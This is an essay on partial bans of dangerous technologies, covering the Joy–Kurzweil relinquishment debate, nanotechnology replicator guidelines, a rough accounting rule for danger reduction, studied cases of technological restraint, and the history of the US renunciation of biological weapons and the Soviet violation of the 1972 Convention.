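# Partial bans on dangerous technologies and whether they reduced the danger

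## What does it mean to give up only part of a technology?

Partial relinquishment means giving up a defined part of a technology while continuing with the rest. The part may be a class of weapon, one technical feature, one line of research, or exports above a certain level of performance. States that joined the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 gave up germ weapons but continued to practice microbiology. The United States has restricted exports of the most powerful chips for artificial intelligence (AI) while still allowing sales of weaker ones. In both cases, governments hoped to remove a danger without losing the technology's benefits.

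Every partial ban draws a *line* between what it forbids and what it allows. Lines are hardest to draw for a *dual-use* technology, which people can use for both peaceful and harmful purposes. A line also does little good unless the parties can check whether others are keeping to it. This checking is called *verification*, and it might involve inspection, measurement from a distance or reports from insiders.

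In 2000, two American technologists argued publicly about how much of a dangerous technology to give up, though they agreed about the danger.

### Joy's case for relinquishment

Bill Joy, chief scientist and co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, warned in *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000) of three fields: genetic engineering, robotics, and nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of atoms and molecules. He thought they differed from earlier dangerous technologies because their products could copy themselves, so one machine or organism could become many, whereas a bomb explodes only once. He also thought they would put mass destruction within reach of small groups, because they would require little except knowledge. Nuclear weapons had required rare materials and closely held information, and chemical and biological weapons programmes had tended to be large.

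Joy considered two other options and rejected both. One was to leave Earth, which would abandon most people and might only carry the problem elsewhere. The other was to build defences. Eric Drexler, the engineer whose 1986 book *Engines of Creation* made nanotechnology famous, had proposed an immune system for the biosphere, made of nanomachines that would find and destroy dangerous replicators. Joy replied that such a shield could itself attack the biosphere, as an immune system can attack the body. The remaining option was relinquishment, which meant holding back the most dangerous technologies by "limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge."

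Readers have usually taken this as a call to abandon whole fields, but his wording is vaguer than that. He never listed the kinds of knowledge he had in mind, and he thought that rice engineered to contain vitamin A was probably a good thing if its developers took care. He wrote that his main worry about genetic engineering was that it could give someone the power to create a plague. Still, the broad reading is defensible, because he presented all three fields as threats and doubted that anyone could neatly separate their safe parts from their unsafe ones.

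Joy's precedent was the unilateral American abandonment of biological weapons, which he called a "shining example of relinquishment". As he saw it, the reasoning was that these weapons took enormous effort to create but would then be easy to copy, so a country that developed them would be arming its future enemies. This is a good example of giving something up, though the United States gave up only one use of biology. Joy's suggestion for nuclear weapons was also partial. He argued that getting rid of all but 100 worldwide would be considerably easier than abolition and would remove the threat of extinction. Both examples are narrower than the remedy that readers took from his essay.

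Joy wrote that the harder it is to distinguish relinquished activities from legitimate ones, the harder it is to verify relinquishment. He considered the distinction fairly simple for nuclear technology in 1945, because military and commercial work were reasonably separable and instruments could detect radioactivity. Genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, he argued, would need checks like those devised for biological weapons, but on an unprecedented scale and inside private companies. He expected strong resistance to the loss of privacy and trade secrets. He also wanted scientists to adopt a code of conduct and report violations, even at great personal sacrifice.

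### Kurzweil's reply

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and technology forecaster, had helped prompt Joy's alarm in a conversation in 1998. In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) accepted that the dangers were real and that the response should include some relinquishment. He wrote that he and Joy disagreed about "the granularity of relinquishment that is both feasible and desirable."

Ray Kurzweil distinguished several levels of relinquishment. The broadest was giving up modern technology altogether, the position of Theodore Kaczynski, the mathematician and bomber known as the Unabomber. The next was giving up a whole field such as nanotechnology, the position Kurzweil attributed to Bill Joy. A narrower level, which Kurzweil called "fine-grained" relinquishment, was giving up particular designs or capabilities while the rest of the field continues.

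Ray Kurzweil opposed giving up whole technologies partly because people would lose benefits such as the cancer treatments that biotechnology might yield. He also thought it was infeasible. Nanotechnology, in his account, results from a trend towards smaller components throughout industry, which countless groups pursue for different reasons, so a government could not cancel it like a single project. In his *Testimony of Ray Kurzweil on the Societal Implications of Nanotechnology* (2003), he told a committee of the US House of Representatives that stopping nanotechnology would mean giving up essentially all technology, which only a totalitarian state could enforce.

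Kurzweil relied mainly on two further reasons. The first was that technology's benefits and risks are deeply intertwined. He quoted Kaczynski's argument that modern technology is a unified system in which medicine depends on chemistry, physics, biology and computer science, so nobody can discard the bad parts and keep only the good. Kurzweil agreed, but disagreed with Kaczynski about whether the risks outweigh the benefits. The second reason was that broad bans drive work underground, where development would continue without ethics or regulation and the least responsible people, including terrorists, would have a monopoly on the expertise.

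Both reasons prove more than Kurzweil needed. Kaczynski's passage attacks selective removal, which is exactly what fine-grained relinquishment is. If technology does more good than harm, it is worth having, but that doesn't show that the harmful parts can be removed while the rest is kept.

The argument that bans drive development underground also counts against narrow bans. Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), a reply to Joy from a group that wanted faster technological change, welcomed fine-grained measures as a guard against accidents but pointed out that less cautious or less benevolent developers would refuse even those. It concluded that open societies should speed up and build defences, because partial relinquishment disarms the responsible. Kurzweil's best answer is probably that a narrow ban leaves most developers with plenty of lawful work, so fewer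 of them have a reason to evade it. That is plausible, but it is a guess about how people behave, and the exchange of 2000 does not settle it.

### Two rules for machines that nobody had built

Kurzweil gave two examples from nanotechnology of relinquishment at what he considered the right level. Both addressed the danger of "grey goo", a runaway population of tiny machines that would destroy the living world by making copies of themselves out of whatever they find.

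The first example came from the Foresight Institute, which Drexler had founded to prepare society for nanotechnology. In February 1999 it held a workshop with a sister institute in Monterey, California, where participants began to draft guidelines for researchers. Kurzweil singled out the rule that "Artificial replicators must not be capable of replication in a natural, uncontrolled environment." This allows a developer to build a machine that copies itself inside a factory using special supplies, but not one that could do so in a field or a river. The drafters listed ways to comply, such as making devices depend on an artificial fuel or "vitamin" that does not occur in nature, and programming termination dates into them. Joy joined a discussion of the draft in May 2000 and suggested requiring developers to carry insurance. Foresight Institute's *Foresight Publishes Guidelines for Development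 of Nanotechnology* (2000) announced the first public version that June.

The second example was the "broadcast architecture" of Ralph Merkle, a nanotechnology researcher who had also attended the Monterey workshop. Most proposed self-copying machines, like all living things, carry a complete set of plans for themselves. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, describe how to separate the part that builds, the constructor, from the part that holds the plans, the computer. One central computer sends instructions to a great many constructors, which carry out each step as they receive it, without storing the plan. In Merkle's early design the instructions travel as sound, and a typical one might tell a constructor to move its arm by one nanometre. These constructors are smaller and simpler, and the operator can quickly switch them to making something else. They are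 also safer, because a constructor that escapes has no instructions and can do nothing by itself. Kurzweil imagined the central computer as a secure server that would not authorise undesirable copying.

Kurzweil held that the scheme is impossible in biology, while Freitas and Merkle observe that cells already use it, where the nucleus sends out messenger molecules and simple structures called ribosomes follow their instructions to build proteins. The two statements are compatible because a ribosome works from broadcast instructions, but the cell, which is what multiplies, contains its own plans. The rule is therefore hard to apply to engineered microbes, which Kurzweil told Congress were the more immediate danger.

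Neither rule had faced a real test by the end of the decade. In an essay comparing nanotechnology with the early days of genetic engineering, Lewis (2009) wrote that self-replicating nanotechnology "is not an existing technology", that it was decades away, and that the basic research of the coming years did not have to wait for rules about escape. Larger and simpler machines had come closer to self-replication. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* reports that experimenters had built and run autonomous replicators at visible scale, while *Engineering a lunar photolithoautotroph on the moon*, an undated paper on self-replicating machinery for the Moon, states that no engineered machine can yet reproduce as living things do. Neither paper provides evidence about whether a rule can keep nanomachines out of the environment. The guidelines cannot be credited with preventing grey goo, because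 nobody could make any.

The reception of the Foresight guidelines gives only a little evidence about whether people would sign up to them. Freitas and Merkle record that the first company to support the guidelines was Zyvex, which employed both of them and had Kurzweil on its board. A 2003 bill in the US Congress called for a study of standards for safe nanotechnology, including standards for self-replicating machines and their release into nature. The final law called only for a study of whether molecular self-assembly was technically feasible. Jacobstein (2006), in *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development*, conceded that open talk of long-term risks and possible regulation had made acceptance difficult.

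According to *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004), Drexler now held that large-scale molecular manufacture did not need self-replicating machines, because small tools fixed in place in a factory could do the work. The Foresight Institute rewrote its guidelines that year so that manufacturing designs should use no replicators, with exceptions only in approved and controlled circumstances. The stricter rule was less of a burden on developers than the old one, because they no longer needed replicators. Kurzweil (2006) agreed that manufacturing could mostly do without self-replication but insisted that grey goo remained possible. He also argued, as Lewis reports, that any defence against hostile replicators would need replicators of its own, in which case a complete ban would also forbid the defence.

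### Where a line can run

The Foresight rule draws its line by technical feature, but other restrictions can cover a single named item. Although they had disagreed about giving up entire fields, Kurzweil and Joy (2005), in the newspaper article *A recipe for destruction*, together objected to the US government's decision to publish the full genome of the 1918 influenza virus. The Foresight Institute quoted their call for international agreements among scientific organisations to limit such publications.

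The table sets out seven kinds of line, with an example of each from this debate.

| Line drawn by | What it forbids | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | An activity with a harmful aim | Jacobstein would consider arms treaties for weapons made with nanotechnology, but not for the manufacturing technology itself |
| Named item | A listed thing, whatever its use | Publication of the 1918 influenza genome |
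| Technical feature | Any design with a certain property | Machines able to copy themselves in the wild |
| Number | Anything beyond a set quantity or level | Joy's ceiling of 100 nuclear weapons |
| Place | An activity outside permitted sites | Mutation of replicators outside a sealed laboratory, which the Foresight Institute discouraged |
| Recipient | Supply to some people or states | Tools for developing molecular manufacturing, reserved for developers who accept the guidelines |
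| Line of research | A class of work, before it yields a product | The physicist Hans Bethe's call, quoted by Joy, for scientists to stop all work on weapons of mass destruction |

These kinds of line overlap. Bethe's appeal also draws a line by purpose, and a workable rule will often combine several kinds. Some are much harder to inspect than others, though. An inspector can count warheads or test whether a machine runs without its special fuel, but enforcing a line by purpose means judging what somebody intends to do with equipment that may look ordinary.

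### Whether the bad part comes away alone

Kaczynski's remark about good and bad parts is the central objection to partial relinquishment. It amounts to the claim that any attempt to remove the dangerous part of a technology will either sacrifice much of the useful part or leave the danger about as great as before.

The cases can test that claim, because entanglement should have observable effects. If the harmful and useful parts rest on the same knowledge, a ban should either hold back the neighbouring field or fail as advances in that field give people the forbidden capability anyway. If defenders need the forbidden technology, as Kurzweil thought they would need replicators, we should find governments claiming exemptions for defensive work and outsiders struggling to tell that work from offensive work. If lawful and unlawful activity look alike, we should find either cheating that went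 undetected for years or inspections so intrusive that companies and states refused them.

How much evasion makes a ban a failure depends on the danger. Jacobstein warned that even a 99.99% effective ban on some forms of nanotechnology could still end with the remaining 0.01% developing and deploying them. This is a serious concern for a machine that copies itself, since one escape might be enough. It matters much less for a weapon whose harm grows with the number in use, because a ban that stopped nearly all of them would prevent nearly all of the harm.

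A single clear case of a danger that shrank while the technology around it flourished would refute the absolute form of the objection. Joy's remarks on verification suggest a weaker version that is harder to dismiss, in which the dangerous part is easier to separate from the rest in some technologies than in others. On that view, a partial ban should hold best where the forbidden activity needs its own materials, sites or equipment, and worst where it is ordinary work done with a different intention.

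## How can we tell whether a partial ban reduced a danger?

Governments can fully obey a ban without making anyone safer. The thing it forbids may have caused little of the harm, or its users may have switched to something just as bad. To judge whether a ban succeeded, we need to know what happened to the *targeted danger*, the specific harm that its drafters said they wanted to reduce.

### A simple accounting rule

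The following rule is a rough device for keeping the relevant quantities apart, and not an established formula:

reduction in danger = s × c × (1 − r)

Here s is the share of the targeted danger that comes from the banned part of the technology, and c is the fraction by which that part's use falls, so c = 1 if everyone gives it up. *Displacement* is the move of users or developers from the banned part to a substitute that serves the same purpose. We measure it with r, the fraction of the removed danger that substitutes bring back. If the substitutes are as dangerous as the banned part, r is also the fraction of the abandoned use that they replace.

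Suppose one type of heater causes 40% of a country's house fires. A ban cuts its use by 75%, but a third of the abandoned heaters are replaced by other models that are just as likely to start a fire. Fires therefore fall by 20% (0.4 × 0.75 × 2/3 = 0.2). An inspector who counted only the banned heaters would report a fall of 75%. If the heater had caused only 5% of fires, even a complete ban with no substitution would have cut fires by only 5%.

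When r is above 1, the ban increases the danger. If households switch to open fires that create 1.5 times the danger the ban removed, the result is 0.4 × 0.75 × (−0.5) = −0.15, so house fires rise by 15%. Stricter enforcement would then cause even more fires, because it raises c.

The rule assumes that harm grows in proportion to use, which is reasonable for heaters but not for self-copying machines. It also leaves out time. A ban that delays a weapon by ten years may be valuable even if it eventually collapses, because it gives people time to prepare defences. Giving up a technology doesn't usually destroy the ability to make it. In *Technically Lost*, Matthijs Maas, a researcher in AI governance, found surprisingly few technologies that humanity has lost for good. But he also found that practical skill can fade within little more than a decade of a production line closing. In the late 1980s,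 for example, the makers of American nuclear warheads forgot how to produce a secret material called FOGBANK, and engineers had to work it out again in the early 2000s. So a long ban may slow a technology's return without making it impossible.

The rule also leaves out deterrence and norms. A state that gives up a weapon might tempt an attacker, or it might reassure a rival enough that the rival disarms too. Banning a minor weapon might create a taboo that spreads to worse ones, or it might make the weapons that stay legal seem more acceptable. Finally, the rule counts only danger. The benefits lost to a ban need to be counted separately, because otherwise a ban on all heating would get a perfect score.

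### What would have happened anyway

The quantity c is hard to measure because it depends on the *counterfactual*, how much the technology would probably have been used without the ban. Comparing use before and after the ban can overstate or understate its effect. If use falls from 100 units to 10, that comparison suggests that c = 0.9. But if a cheaper replacement would have reduced use to 20 anyway, the ban only halved it, and c = 0.5. If use stays at 100, the same comparison suggests that c = 0, but if use would otherwise have doubled, the ban again halved it, and c = 0.5.

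Most technologies that disappear do so because they don't work, they cost too much, or something better replaces them. Physics World's *Exercising caution in the face of techno-optimism* reviews a book by the environmental scientist Vaclav Smil, who sorts failed inventions into those that proved problematic, those that never fulfilled their promise and those that nobody has yet achieved. Only the problematic ones are likely candidates for relinquishment, and even then a ban may have come after buyers had already switched to something else.

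The Roots of Progress' *When should we be surprised that an invention took “so long”?* points out that an invention must be technically possible and must also sell at a price somebody will pay. The Roots of Progress argues elsewhere that anyone who claims a device could have appeared much earlier has to examine every part, material and manufacturing process and rule each one out as the obstacle. The same standard seems fair for bans. Before crediting a treaty with stopping a weapon, a historian should show that the weapon would have worked and that some government would have paid for it.

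### Which cases we get to see

Historians can only study the cases that left evidence. In *Paths Untaken* (2022), an essay for the legal site Verfassungsblog, Maas argues that people mostly remember new weapons and failures of arms control, while few remember the weapons that nobody built. Some proposals left no public record. He concludes that we probably underestimate how often people have held back. Scholars' habits may add to the problem. The academic volume *Technologies in Decline* describes an "innovation bias", in which researchers study how technologies rise and neglect how they fall.

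Secrecy, by contrast, can make a ban look more effective than it is. Outsiders can't tell a state that keeps its promise from one that cheats skilfully, so a ban can seem successful for years before anyone discovers a violation, if anyone ever does. Rick Korzekwa of AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, gives Soviet research on biological weapons as his best example of this in *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* (2023).

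Missing records of unbuilt technologies lead us to undercount decisions to hold back, and hidden violations lead us to overrate how well the known bans worked. Someone could easily make both mistakes at once, and we have no reason to expect them to cancel out.

### Maas's list of restraint

Maas has tried to recover some of the forgotten cases. In online comments, he describes a list of about 160 possible cases in which people delayed a technology, held back from it or abandoned it after developing it. He warns that many entries need much more analysis and that his ratings of how strong the restraint was are subjective.

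His 2022 essay gives varied examples. Treaties ended the weather-control programmes of the Vietnam era. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all abandoned "death dust", a radiological weapon. The physicist Edward Teller's 10-gigaton bomb, about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, was never built. The United States also abandoned Project Westford, a plan to secure radio communications by putting half a billion copper needles into orbit. English investors ignored mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. If that account is right, their mistaken belief had a larger effect than many actual bans.

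This is useful evidence that people sometimes turn down technologies that others expected them to build, but much weaker evidence about whether this reduces danger. Most entries provide evidence about c in the accounting rule but leave s and r unknown. For example, the superpowers gave up Teller's bomb design but still built enough smaller weapons to destroy each other. Many entries also concern only one or two countries, and a country's restraint does little to make the world safer if a rival carries on.

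Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, a reader of the essay, raised a more basic question, which was whether the cases had technical, economic and military causes rather than being the result of culture and historical accident. Maas had written that electric cars held an equal share of the American market in the 1900s but declined because buyers came to see petrol cars as more masculine and wanted to go touring. Gietelink Oldenziel found this deeply implausible. He argued that batteries were poor, and that even between 1990 and 2020 their energy density rose about fivefold, which suggests how much room for improvement remained. Another reader replied that the two kinds of cause are hard to separate, since more enthusiasm for electric cars might have brought more investment and so better batteries.

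Maas had already responded to the general complaint in his essay. He accepts that some technologies were abandoned because their developers thought them unworkable, too expensive or redundant. But he thinks historians use this explanation too readily, assuming that a state which turned down a powerful technology must have known it would never work. In other cases, he finds that political instability, rivalry between institutions or diplomatic bargaining was decisive. In "a few cases", restraint seems to have come from real concern about risks, treaty commitments, international standing or public pressure.

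That answer refutes the claim that nobody ever gives up a workable technology for reasons of principle. However, "a few" is far fewer than 160, and no one can say how many entries would survive the objection without checking each case, so the list is best treated as a set of leads. I also think Gietelink Oldenziel is right that the burden of proof in the electric car case is on whoever prefers the cultural explanation.

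### AI Impacts and resisted temptations

AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for cases in which someone could have expected to capture substantial value from a technology but held back because of harms that would mostly fall on others. This criterion is meant to exclude ordinary failures, such as useless or overpriced inventions that nobody was tempted to pursue. The researchers found candidates by brainstorming, asking around and searching related work, so the cases are not a representative sample. *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three cases they have investigated, with rough estimates of what was at stake.

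| Technology | Estimated value forgone | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | Scientists and environmental groups opposed the necessary experiments |
| Nuclear power, in some countries | Billions to tens of billions of dollars, and thousands to tens of thousands of lives, a year | Political decisions and costly regulation |
| Human challenge trials for COVID-19 vaccines | $1–10 trillion and 100,000 to 1 million lives in total | Ethics boards had more to fear from approving a trial than from refusing it |

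**Geoengineering** here means spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight and cool the planet. The case study, AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), puts the direct cost at only $1–10 billion a year. Until 2006, a taboo limited scientific journals to one or two papers a year on the subject. The atmospheric chemist Paul Crutzen then broke the taboo, and by 2009 journals were publishing more than 50 a year. Researchers attempted two outdoor experiments after 2010, but neither took place. According to Harvard Magazine's *Emergency Response to Climate Tipping Points* (2024), no such experiment had yet been done in the stratosphere, and a related Harvard project had recently stopped.

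Opponents often argue that geoengineering would weaken efforts to cut emissions, or that it needs a system of global governance first. AI Impacts doubts that either argument explains the restraint, since large countries often pursue their interests where international law is unclear. It thinks the lack of research matters more. Korzekwa notes that this is circular. Critics oppose experiments because nobody has shown the technology to be safe, and nobody can show that without experiments. Without experiments, we also cannot estimate how much danger the restraint averted. AI Impacts asserts that the risks are much smaller than those of continued warming, but Carnegie Endowment's *Geoengineering* (2025) says we lack the analytical frameworks to weigh such trade-offs.

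Nuclear power offers better evidence, because countries made different choices about the same technology. Italy closed all four of its plants by 1990 after a referendum, while France gets about 70% of its electricity from nuclear power, so it is hard to argue that Italy gave up something unworkable. The American case is less clear. AI Impacts reports that reactors begun in the late 1970s cost nine times as much as those begun in the 1960s, largely because of stricter safety rules, but it is unsure whether activists intended this or regulators had no incentive to get plants built. Korzekwa adds that building fewer plants slowed the learning that normally makes a technology cheaper. Restraint can therefore make a technology look like a commercial failure later. It may also be temporary. Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes technology companies partnering with start-ups that are developing new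 reactors.

Germany's closure of half its nuclear plants shows how a government can carry out a ban while overall harm rises. According to research by Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, cited by AI Impacts, avoiding nuclear waste and accidents was worth about $0.2 billion a year. The replacement power, some of it from coal, caused an estimated 1,100 extra deaths a year from air pollution and $1.8 billion a year in climate damage. Counting the climate damage alone, r is 1.8 ÷ 0.2 = 9. Someone who defines the targeted danger as radiation could still call the policy a success, so the danger has to be defined before the policy is judged.

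**Human challenge trials** deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine or treatment. Researchers ran the first one for a COVID-19 vaccine only after regulators had approved several vaccines by the usual route. Prindle Institute's *Medical Challenge Trials* reports an estimate that early trials would have brought licensing forward by one to eight months and saved between 720,000 and 5,760,000 years of life. The upper figure is eight times the lower one, so nearly all the uncertainty is about the number of months. Such trials remain lawful but rare. PharmaVoice, a trade publication, reports around 30 new ones a year, about 2% of all infectious disease trials.

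All three studies put more effort into measuring the benefits people gave up than the dangers they avoided. Korzekwa also questions whether anyone was tempted, since the benefits would have been spread across society and no single actor could have captured most of them. Pfizer and Moderna, for example, might have earned little extra by launching their vaccines two months earlier. If so, they might have skipped challenge trials even without the ethical objections, and the case would be weak evidence that those objections held anyone back.

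## Did the ban on biological weapons make them less of a danger?

Biological weapons use living organisms such as bacteria and viruses, or the poisons that organisms make, to harm people, animals or crops. By the late 1960s both the United States and the Soviet Union had advanced programmes. The American programme had a laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland, an open-air test site in Utah, and a factory at Pine Bluff in Arkansas that made the agents and loaded them into bombs and spray tanks (Tucker and Mahan, 2009, *President Nixon’s Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program*). President Richard Nixon gave up these weapons in November 1969, and in 1972 governments agreed a treaty that called on all other countries to do the same.

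Counting attacks is a poor way to judge the ban. According to Carus (2017), in *A Short History of Biological Warfare*, almost all the known victims of biological warfare were Chinese, mostly civilians killed in Japanese attacks before the end of the Second World War. States had hardly used the weapons in the 25 years before Nixon's decision, so the lack of large attacks since then doesn't show that the ban worked. A better measure is which states kept programmes and what those programmes could do, but governments try hard to hide this.

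### Separating germs from gas

American officials had long treated chemical and biological warfare as a single subject, known as CBW. In 1969 Melvin Laird, Nixon's secretary of defense, asked for a review of both programmes. He also told his staff that it was important to stop using the joint term, because it lumped together a chemical warfare programme and a biological research programme, according to the summaries in the U.S. Department of State's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*. The army had attracted bad publicity in 1968, when thousands of sheep died near its Utah test site after a nerve gas test, but it still wanted to keep chemical weapons. Separating the two programmes meant the government could give up biological weapons without weakening its case for keeping chemical ones.

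That October, according to National Security Council minutes, Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, presented officials with three choices for biological weapons. The United States could keep a full arsenal, including lethal agents and the option of using them first. It could keep only agents that incapacitate people, or only research and development. The officials asked for a clearer distinction between offensive and defensive research.

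Nixon limited the biological programme to defensive research. The National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), which put his decision into effect, dropped the term CBW (chemical and biological warfare) and set separate rules for the two kinds of weapon. The United States would keep chemical weapons to deter other countries from using theirs, and to retaliate if deterrence failed. It promised not to use them first, but this promise did not cover tear gas or herbicides, both of which American forces were using in Vietnam. It renounced all biological warfare, even in retaliation. The text of the order contradicts one National Security Archive account, which says the decision also ended offensive chemical programmes.

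Although research was restricted to defence, scientists could still study the "offensive aspects" of biological agents where they needed to know what to defend against. An exception like this is hard to avoid, since nobody can design a vaccine or a detector without some idea of what an attacker might do. But it meant that the same experiment could be allowed or forbidden depending on its purpose.

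### Why the armed forces did not fight harder

The Joint Chiefs of Staff preferred to keep an offensive option, but few commanders had plans that relied on one. Germs take days to make anyone ill, so they are of little use in a battle. Their effect depends on the weather, living agents deteriorate in storage, and an infectious disease may spread to the attacker's own troops or to neutral countries. The United States also had nuclear weapons to deter a biological attack and was keeping its chemical weapons. In his public statement, Nixon stressed that the consequences of biological weapons were unpredictable and might be uncontrollable.

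In *Biological warfare*, a review of a history of the American programme in Issues in Science and Technology, Jonathan Tucker wrote that Nixon ended the programme just as 25 years of effort had "finally reached fruition". But a weapon can do well in trials and still add little to an arsenal that already includes hydrogen bombs. Biological weapons were potentially far more useful to countries without nuclear weapons, so the United States had a reason to discourage everyone from developing them. Joy later admired this reasoning.

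Nixon also expected political credit. According to the National Security Archive, he sought publicity as a peacemaker and had Kissinger tell the White House staff that Lyndon Johnson, the previous president, could not have achieved as much. Yet neither Nixon nor Kissinger mentions the decision in his memoirs, perhaps because they did not think they had given up much.

### The dispute over toxins

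Nixon's announcement did not mention toxins, which are poisons that living things produce, such as the one that causes botulism. Toxins come from organisms, but they cannot reproduce or spread from one person to another, and they affect the body much as a chemical weapon does. An official could therefore reasonably argue either that the ban covered them or that it did not.

Army scientists whose work on germs had just lost its purpose began rewriting their research proposals to focus on toxins, so that the work could continue as part of the chemical programme. The New York Times soon reported that government agencies disagreed about whether toxins counted as chemical or biological, and the Department of Defense prepared a paper on the article.

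The White House ordered a review. The National Security Council's *NSSM 085* gave officials until 16 January 1970 to report on how toxins were produced, how useful they were to the military and how each possible policy would affect the country's international position. The review produced three options.

| Option | Toxins grown from organisms | Toxins made by chemical synthesis |
|---|---|---|
| I | Keep the right to make weapons | Keep the right to make weapons |
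| II | Renounce | Keep the right to make weapons |
| III | Renounce | Renounce |

Nixon's science adviser, Lee DuBridge, recommended Option II. DuBridge (1970), in *Memorandum From the President's Science Adviser*, argued that it would satisfy most critics, because the United States would clearly have no military need to keep a biological production plant at Pine Bluff. It would also let the Department of Defense develop toxin weapons once chemists could synthesise toxins like ordinary chemicals. Distinguishing toxins by how they were made had some logic, because people were worried about the factory for growing germs, which Option II would have closed.

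Gerard Smith, the director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, wanted Option III. In *Memorandum From the Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency* (Smith, 1970), he saw no persuasive case for retaliating with toxins when the country already had lethal chemical weapons and was planning more. He thought keeping the option would do far too much political damage. It would undermine the credibility of the November announcement, make it harder to win support for a treaty Britain had proposed, and complicate ratification of the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which prohibits the use of chemical and biological weapons in war. It might also encourage other countries to take an interest in toxins. He recommended keeping enough defensive research to guard against technological surprise.

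Some officials worried that giving up a chemically made toxin would blur the distinction the government had just drawn between chemical and biological weapons. Smith replied that he did not think this would weaken the American position in negotiations or prevent the United States from demanding whatever verification it wanted in a future agreement on chemical weapons.

The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, who had known Kissinger for years, also argued for complete renunciation. He wrote a paper for Kissinger called "What Policy for Toxins?", dated January 1970 in the Meselson CBW Archive's *Nixon Biological Weapons Decision 1969*.

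Nixon chose Option III in February 1970. The White House called it a significant step that the country was willing to take unilaterally, according to a New York Times report reprinted by the Federation of American Scientists. Officials gave two practical reasons. Making toxins in quantity required much the same facilities as making germs, so other countries could not have known which of the two an American plant was producing. And if chemists learned to synthesise toxins, the product would be the same as the natural one and have the same effects.

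These are good arguments against Option II as well as Option I. Under Option II, two identical samples of a poison could have had different legal status depending on how they were made, and tests might not have revealed the difference. The line would also have moved as chemistry improved. In 1970 chemists could not synthesise the toxins of military interest in useful quantities, so the army would have given up the toxins it could make while keeping the right to those it hoped to synthesise later. A foreign government could easily have seen this as a delay rather than a renunciation.

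The wider ban also took very little military capability away from the United States, which could give up toxins and still retaliate with nerve gas. Someone in Smith's position would have found it much harder to win the argument if toxins had been the only weapon of their kind.

Over the next three years the United States destroyed its entire stockpile of biological weapons, and part of Fort Detrick became a centre for cancer research. But Nixon's direct order was violated at least once. In 1975 a Senate committee learned that the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had kept about 11 grams of shellfish toxin without being noticed. That is a tiny amount next to a military stockpile, but it was enough to kill many people.

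### What the Convention forbids and permits

The Soviet Union had wanted a single treaty on chemical and biological weapons, but in 1971 it accepted Britain's proposal to deal with biological weapons first. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and entered into force in 1975. It was the first multilateral disarmament treaty to ban the production of an entire category of weapons. A comparable ban on chemical weapons took another two decades.

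Article I of the Convention forbids members to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire or keep any microbe, other biological agent or toxin of a kind or in an amount that no peaceful purpose justifies. Peaceful purposes include preventing disease and protecting people against it. The article applies the same ban to weapons, equipment and means of delivery designed to use such agents or toxins for hostile purposes. Article II requires members to destroy what they already have or divert it to peaceful purposes. The ban covers toxins "whatever their origin or method of production", so Nixon's answer to the toxin dispute became the rule for all members.

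Members may still keep and grow dangerous pathogens, make vaccines from them and study defences. The Convention does not list banned organisms because it defines what is banned by purpose, an approach called the *general-purpose criterion*. It also does not specify how much of an agent a member may hold.

The Convention has no system for verifying compliance. Britain and the United States doubted that inspectors could reliably find a violation, since a plant that makes vaccines could also make weapons, and its operators could clean it before inspectors arrived. The Soviet Union opposed inspections on its territory. The Nixon administration was willing to accept a treaty without verification because it had already decided to give up the weapons whatever other countries did. A member that suspects cheating can complain to the United Nations Security Council, but each of the Council's five permanent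 members can veto any action against itself.

Joy argued that giving up a technology is harder to verify when the forbidden activity resembles a legitimate one. The negotiators of the biological weapons ban saw this difficulty but signed anyway, because they had decided that a promise they could not check was better than none.

### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union signed the Convention and then greatly expanded its programme. Soviet biologists, including the influential Yuri Ovchinnikov, had persuaded the leadership that the new science of genetics would have military uses and that the country was falling behind. In 1973 and 1974 the government set up Biopreparat, an officially civilian network of institutes and factories that made medicines and vaccines but also developed weapons for the military. Biopreparat eventually employed about 30,000 people, and the whole programme perhaps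 60,000. These figures are approximate because they come largely from people who worked in the programme, but nobody doubts that it was the largest biological weapons programme in history.

An accident nearly exposed the Soviet program in April 1979, when anthrax broke out in the city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence suspected a leak from a military laboratory in the city but could not prove it, and some respected scientists, including Meselson, found the Soviet explanation plausible for years. Meselson later led a team that visited the city and mapped where the victims had been. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory, a pattern that fits an airborne release but not contaminated meat. By the time his team published this in 1994, the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin,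 had acknowledged that the military was responsible.

The outside world learned of the programme's full scale only from defectors. Vladimir Pasechnik, who had run one of Biopreparat's institutes, fled to Britain in 1989, and Ken Alibek, its deputy director, left for the United States in 1992. Yeltsin confirmed the programme's existence in April 1992 and ordered it to stop. The largest violation of the Convention had lasted for about 17 years after the treaty came into force.

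Alibek also said that he and his Soviet colleagues had assumed that Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons was a hoax and that the Americans had only hidden their programme better. This made the Soviet work seem defensive to them. Alibek changed his mind after he visited the former American weapons sites in December 1991 and found that they had closed.

Inspections in the 1970s might have removed one justification for the Soviet build-up, but they would not necessarily have prevented it. Soviet leaders also wanted the weapons for their own sake, and they had refused the inspections that would have settled the question. The hoax theory was convenient for people whose jobs depended on it, so it is hard to say how much it contributed to the build-up.

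The episode does show a weakness in giving up weapons unilaterally. Destroying its weapons did little to help the United States reassure the Soviet Union, the rival it most wanted to reassure, because Soviet officials could not tell whether it had stopped or was pretending. If they had known about the exception for research into "offensive aspects", it would not have reassured them.

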